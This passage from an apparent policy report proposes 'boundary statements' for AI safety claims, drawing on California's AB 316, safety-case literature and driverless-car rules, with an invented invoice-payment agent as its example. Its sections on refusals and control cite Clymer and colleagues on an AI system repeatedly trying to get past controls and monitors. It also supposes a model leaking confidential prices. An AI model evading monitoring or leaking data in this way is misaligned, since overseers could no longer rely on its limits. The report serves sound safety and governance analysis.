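A company that exaggerates its software's independence to customers might also want to do so in court, where blaming the AI could help it avoid paying for harm. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

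Even if nobody approved the action and the AI really did choose it, that is no defence under the law. A court can therefore reject the argument without deciding whether the AI was an agent. The person suing must still prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant is legally responsible for the harm.

AB 316 doesn't rule out every argument about boundaries. The table shows how the law might apply if defendants made arguments like those above in a California lawsuit over harm caused by AI. None of the three cases tested the law, so the table's answers are inferences from its wording.

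| Argument | Who or what it blames | Would AB 316 bar it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is responsible for its own statements | The AI | Yes |
| The passenger should have read the linked page | The person harmed | No |
| Employers, not the software's vendor, rejected the applicants | The customer | No |
| The shopper, not the assistant's maker, accessed the site | The user | No |

Only the first argument relies on the AI's independence. The others are about what people did, and defendants can still raise them. Some may fail for other reasons, as the argument about the linked page did in Moffatt's case.

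In the order in Mobley's case, Lin addresses a similar problem under federal law, warning against letting companies escape liability for hiring decisions by saying they have handed the job to someone else, including an AI. Connecticut has gone further for employers. A state law in effect since October 2026 bars them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

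## Which boundary should each kind of safety claim have to state?

A company can call its AI safe, or deny that it is an agent, without stating which software, tools and people the claim covers. By contrast, regulators require makers of driverless cars to declare the conditions in which their cars will operate. This practice and the older one of writing safety cases suggest what a safety claim about an AI system should have to include.

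### How a safety case works

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) note that six UK industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Developers start writing the safety case early and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

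*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The furniture maker might claim that its invoice program can't send more than €5,000 without the clerk's approval. Its evidence might be 40 test payments above that limit, all of which the software blocked. If the furniture maker ran those tests on a dummy bank, it has to explain in its argument why the real bank account would behave the same way.

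Clymer and colleagues want developers to start by describing what they call the AI macrosystem, meaning all the AI models, other software and people involved, along with the setting. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4, the macrosystem includes millions of running copies of the model, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing how the company deploys it. The developer then lists the outcomes it must prevent and justifies its assumptions about the setting. Next, it divides the macrosystem into smaller parts and assesses the risk from each part alone and from the parts together. The safety case covers a fixed period, and extending it requires a new assessment.

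Safety cases for AI often fall short of this. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many compared a system with a baseline without defining how much risk was acceptable. Many also didn't say how recent or independent their evidence was. At most 10% connected their claims to monitoring after release.

### Declared conditions for driverless cars

An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as first adopted, defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task within a specific domain. This definition already includes both a boundary, around the hardware and software, and a set of conditions.

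The regulation also includes a form on which manufacturers must describe the operating conditions, the sensors, the control units and the connections between components. They must list anything outside the vehicle that the system needs, and explain when the system sends a person a request for help. That person may, for example, confirm a manoeuvre while the car is standing still, but may not drive. An identification number tracks the software relevant to the approval.

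According to the California DMV, a manufacturer applying for a deployment permit for most vehicles must certify at least 50,000 test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", meaning the declared operating conditions. The law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that manufacturers need a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including a change to the days of operation. Running the same cars on Sundays too could therefore require more evidence.

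In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show their systems pose no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring them on the road. The rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

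Operating conditions are harder to define for AI agents than for cars. A car's sensors can detect heavy rain, but an office agent may have no reliable way to recognise that a request is outside the conditions its makers tested. Still, California's rules show that a regulator can tie permission to stated conditions, and require new evidence when those conditions change, without first deciding whether the car is an agent.

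### Six claims and their boundaries

The table is this report's own proposal. Its first three rows adapt arguments that Clymer and colleagues call inability, trustworthiness and control.

| Claim | Boundary to state | What else to state | Why a narrower boundary fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It cannot do X" | The model with the strongest foreseeable scaffold | How hard the testers tried, and when | Someone can add a better scaffold |
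| "It is not disposed to do X" | The model, tested inside the systems it will run in | Which systems, and how many inputs | The model may behave differently with other inputs and tools |
| "It refuses misuse" | The deployed system with its monitoring | What happens when the monitoring catches someone | A persistent user can keep trying |
| "It is supervised" | The human-AI system | Approval data, such as the share of planted errors people caught | An approval button doesn't show that anyone checks |
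| "It is not an agent by design" | The component, plus what may be connected to it | Who enforces the restrictions | A short loop can turn it into an agent |
| "It falls outside this law" | Whatever the law regulates | Which law, and which version | The claim answers a question the law doesn't ask |

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A claim that a model can't do something is ambitious because it is supposed to hold whatever people do with the model. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could support such a claim. A red team lists strategies that a user or the AI could follow to cause harm, then designs test tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do. If the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on them, the developer has good evidence that it can't carry out the strategies.

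Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the red team probably won't find the best scaffold for every task. The team therefore has to argue that its scaffolds come close to what a bad actor could build, or that someone will watch for better ones and reassess the model. A test of the bare model supports neither argument, and even a test with one scaffold can miss much of what a model can do, as GPT-5.4's results on scientific tasks showed. McDermid and colleagues also doubt how strong an argument from inability can be when nobody fully understands the model. Stating the effort and the date at least lets a reader judge how much was tried.

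A claim about disposition says that the model won't do the harmful thing, even though it could. The evidence is how the model behaves in many situations, so those situations have to resemble the ones it will face. If the furniture maker's program gives the model long PDFs from strangers and a payment tool, a test with short, polite questions in a chat window covers very little of its future work. In particular, models that refuse harmful requests in chat often don't refuse them when using tools.

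Tests in the right system can still miss rare inputs that cause serious misbehaviour, which Clymer and colleagues call black swans. Suppose one input in 100,000 makes the model send confidential prices to a competitor. A test with 10,000 randomly chosen inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a product that handles a million inputs a day would receive about ten such inputs daily. The claim should therefore state the number of test inputs and the expected amount of use.

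### Refusals and supervision

Much of the protection behind the claim "It refuses misuse" can come from other software, even though the claim sounds like it is about the model. Lee and colleagues distinguish between refusals the model learned in training and those that depend on filters or other software around it. A customer who connects the same model to a different scaffold gets the trained refusals but may not get the filters.

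Monitoring matters because a user can try more than once. Suppose each attempt to misuse a product succeeds 2% of the time. Without monitoring, someone who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Now suppose that monitoring also catches the user in 30% of attempts, and the company then permanently blocks them. The remaining 68% of attempts fail unnoticed and simply lead to another try. The chance of succeeding before being caught is therefore

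2 ÷ (2 + 30) = 6.25%.

Clymer and colleagues use this formula for an AI system that repeatedly tries to get past controls. They warn that attempts aren't independent, because the attacker can learn from each unnoticed failure. To allow for this, they suggest giving the attacker some practice attempts before measuring the success rate. The calculation also assumes that blocking works. If the user can open a new account in five minutes, the figure is closer to 87% again, so the claim should state what happens after the monitoring catches someone.

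If the claim is that an AI system is supervised, the test has to include the people supervising it. Lee and colleagues describe a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who review bids for government contracts. They compared the human-AI pair with a pair of humans on 200 artificial bids. The human pair's reviews were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the human-AI pair's 2.8%, below the 5% limit set in advance.

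This is the right boundary because it covers the human and the AI together. But consistency is only indirect evidence of good supervision. If the human reviewer started copying the AI's scores, the two would agree more often and the figure would improve, even though nobody was checking the AI anymore. Approval data should therefore include how often people catch planted errors, such as the forged invoices the furniture maker could use to test its clerk.

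### Design and law

"It is not an agent by design" can be true of a component but false of a product someone builds with it. The delivery predictor only output probabilities until an engineer added a few lines of code that acted on them. The claim should therefore state what customers may connect to the component and what stops them from connecting anything else.

Lee and colleagues give examples of claims with limits like these, such as "System X can execute only whitelisted tools within its isolated environment." Software can enforce a whitelist, or list of approved items, which makes it stronger than a contract. If a developer assumes that its customers will follow the terms of service, Clymer and colleagues want it to justify that assumption separately. The predictor's developer could honestly claim, "It outputs probabilities and nothing else. Our licence forbids connecting it to software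 that places orders, but we can't detect whether a customer does."

Whether a product falls outside a law depends on what that law regulates. Suppose a company sells driving software to carmakers and says that its product isn't an automated driving system because it includes no hardware. That may be correct under the EU regulation's definition, but the finished car, including the software, still needs the authority's approval. The seller of the invoice program can truthfully say that it has no duties under California's SB 53, which covers developers of very large models, but that doesn't settle whether it has duties under the EU's AI Act, which also regulates AI systems.

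### A boundary statement for the invoice program

A *boundary statement* specifies in writing which components, permissions, people and period a safety claim covers. The format below is also this report's proposal, modelled partly on the EU's form for driverless cars. All the details are invented, including a new daily limit of €20,000.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without the clerk's approval, the program can't send a payment above €5,000 or more than €20,000 in a day |
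| Components and versions | Rented model, version 4.1; scaffold, version 2.7; bank payment tool, version 1.3 |
| Tools and permissions | Reads the mailbox, orders and delivery records; emails suppliers; pays from one bank account, only through the payment tool; can't change the limits |
| People | One clerk approves larger payments; the finance manager can change the limits |
| Period | 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027 |
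| Evidence level | Deployed system: a review of the payment tool's code and the account's permissions, and 60 attempts to exceed a limit on a dummy bank, all blocked |
| Transfer premise | The real account has the same permissions as the dummy account, and the program has no other way to spend money |
| Events that void it | Any new way to spend money; any change to the payment tool, the limits or the account's permissions; anyone else gaining the power to approve payments |

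The evidence level is the boundary at which someone collected the evidence. Here it is the deployed system, but for another claim it could be the model alone. A written transfer premise gives the insurer something specific to check, such as whether the program can also use a company card.

The insurer can also calculate that at most €140,000 could leave the account in a week without anyone approving it. It couldn't have got this figure from "our AI is not an agent". The claim doesn't cover whether the payments are correct, so the insurer would need a separate statement about how often the program pays the wrong amount or the wrong supplier.

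In February, the furniture maker starts buying hinges from a supplier that accepts only cards, and the software's seller adds a card payment tool. The card has a limit of €10,000 per purchase. The model, the clerk and the bank payment tool stay the same. But the code that enforces the €5,000 limit runs only for bank transfers, so the program could now spend €8,200 on hinges without involving the clerk.

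The statement becomes void as soon as the company connects the card tool, even if the program never uses it and has done nothing wrong. The insurer can no longer rely on the 60 blocked attempts, because none of them involved a card.

To restore the claim, the company has to lower the card's limit to €5,000, count card purchases towards the daily total, test both limits with the card, and issue a new statement. If it only lowered the card's limit, the program could still send €20,000 through the bank and then spend more by card on the same day. A separate statement about how accurately the program reads invoices could stay in force, because the new tool doesn't affect that.

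### Small firms and frequent changes

Requirements like California's would be far too demanding for a furniture maker that uses an invoice program. Even a light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial deployment, and Covington warns that manufacturers may have to allow for the time regulators need when they plan changes. A boundary statement for an invoice program could fit on one page. The seller could fill in the components and versions for all its customers, and each customer could add its own permissions and people.

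Most of the cost comes from testing. A small firm that has done no testing can write "none" as its evidence level at no cost, and the insurer still gets the information it needs, though the firm might then pay more for insurance. A day of filling in the form is also a larger burden for a company with eight employees than for one with 8,000, so a regulator could reasonably require statements only for systems that can cause serious harm.

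Frequent updates are a harder problem. Lee and colleagues point out that the company running an AI system often rents the model from another company, which can change it without notice. If every update voided every statement, a product that was updated weekly would never have a valid one.

The events that void a statement should therefore depend on what it claims. A new version of the model would void a claim about how often the model misreads an invoice, but not a claim about the invoice program's payment limits, because the payment tool enforces those limits whatever the model outputs. Similarly, the EU's identification number for driving software covers only the software that matters for the approval.

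For claims that do depend on the model, Lee and colleagues suggest a standard argument that a system is still safe after an update. The developer shows that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version did no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that measurements from daily use are within preset limits. Software can run many of these tests overnight. But small losses can accumulate if each version only has to be almost as good as the one before. If every update may add half a percentage point to the error rate, ten updates could add five. Also comparing each version with the first approved one would prevent this.

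None of this helps a company that doesn't know its model has changed. It needs a contract that keeps the model version fixed or requires notice of changes. Without one, it can only claim that the program passed its tests on a certain day.

### Where the list should end

Someone could always object that a boundary statement has left something out, because every system is part of a larger one. The invoice program depends on the clerk, who depends on the finance manager, and the payments depend on the bank, its computers and the electricity supply.

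A practical rule is to include inside the boundary anything whose change could make the claim false, and to list as assumptions the things the company can't check. The bank's own software belongs among the assumptions. The electricity supply can be left out, because a power cut wouldn't cause the program to exceed its limits. Clymer and colleagues similarly include whatever a deployed AI needs in order to work and be safe, and treat the users and services it interacts with as its setting. Applying the rule still takes judgement, because people can disagree about which changes are likely enough to matter.

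Some products are meant to have no limits. The international standard for describing operating conditions, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, treats a Level 5 car's domain as unlimited. General-purpose office agents are sold in much the same way. The seller of such an agent can still write a boundary statement, but a claim that the agent is safe for any task needs evidence from a very wide range of tasks. If the seller has tested only email and scheduling, it should limit the claim to those.

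### Empty forms

A company could fill in every box without learning anything. The transfer premise is especially easy to fake, since a company could write "we expect similar behaviour in use" about almost any product. Lee and colleagues' review shows that even published safety cases often omit basic information about their evidence.

Some entries are easy to check, though. An engineer hired by the insurer could compare the list of tools with the program's settings, then try to send €5,001. If the payment went through, the statement would be false.

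Clymer and colleagues also recommend that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. They want auditors to keep checking whether a case still holds and to withdraw approval if it doesn't. McDermid and colleagues think that hearing both sides could have considerable merit, given how uncertain the properties of advanced AI are. A written statement helps the critic, because a stated premise is easier to attack than an unstated one. It will probably achieve very little if nobody outside the company reads it.

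### Uses that a model's provider can't foresee

The company that trained the model can't write a boundary statement for every product its customers might build. It can still state what it tested, such as the model with two named scaffolds, a mailbox and no payment tool. It can also list the conditions customers must meet, such as using separate software to limit any payments.

The furniture maker would then know that the provider's results don't cover payments, and that it must either supply the transfer premise or run its own tests. This divides the work according to what each company knows. Providers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice should already have results of this kind.

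If a provider releases a model's weights and claims that the model can't help anyone break into a bank, conditions for customers don't support the claim, because anyone can download the model, ignore the conditions and add any scaffold. The provider has to test the model with the strongest scaffold it can foresee and with fine-tuning, and state the date of the tests.
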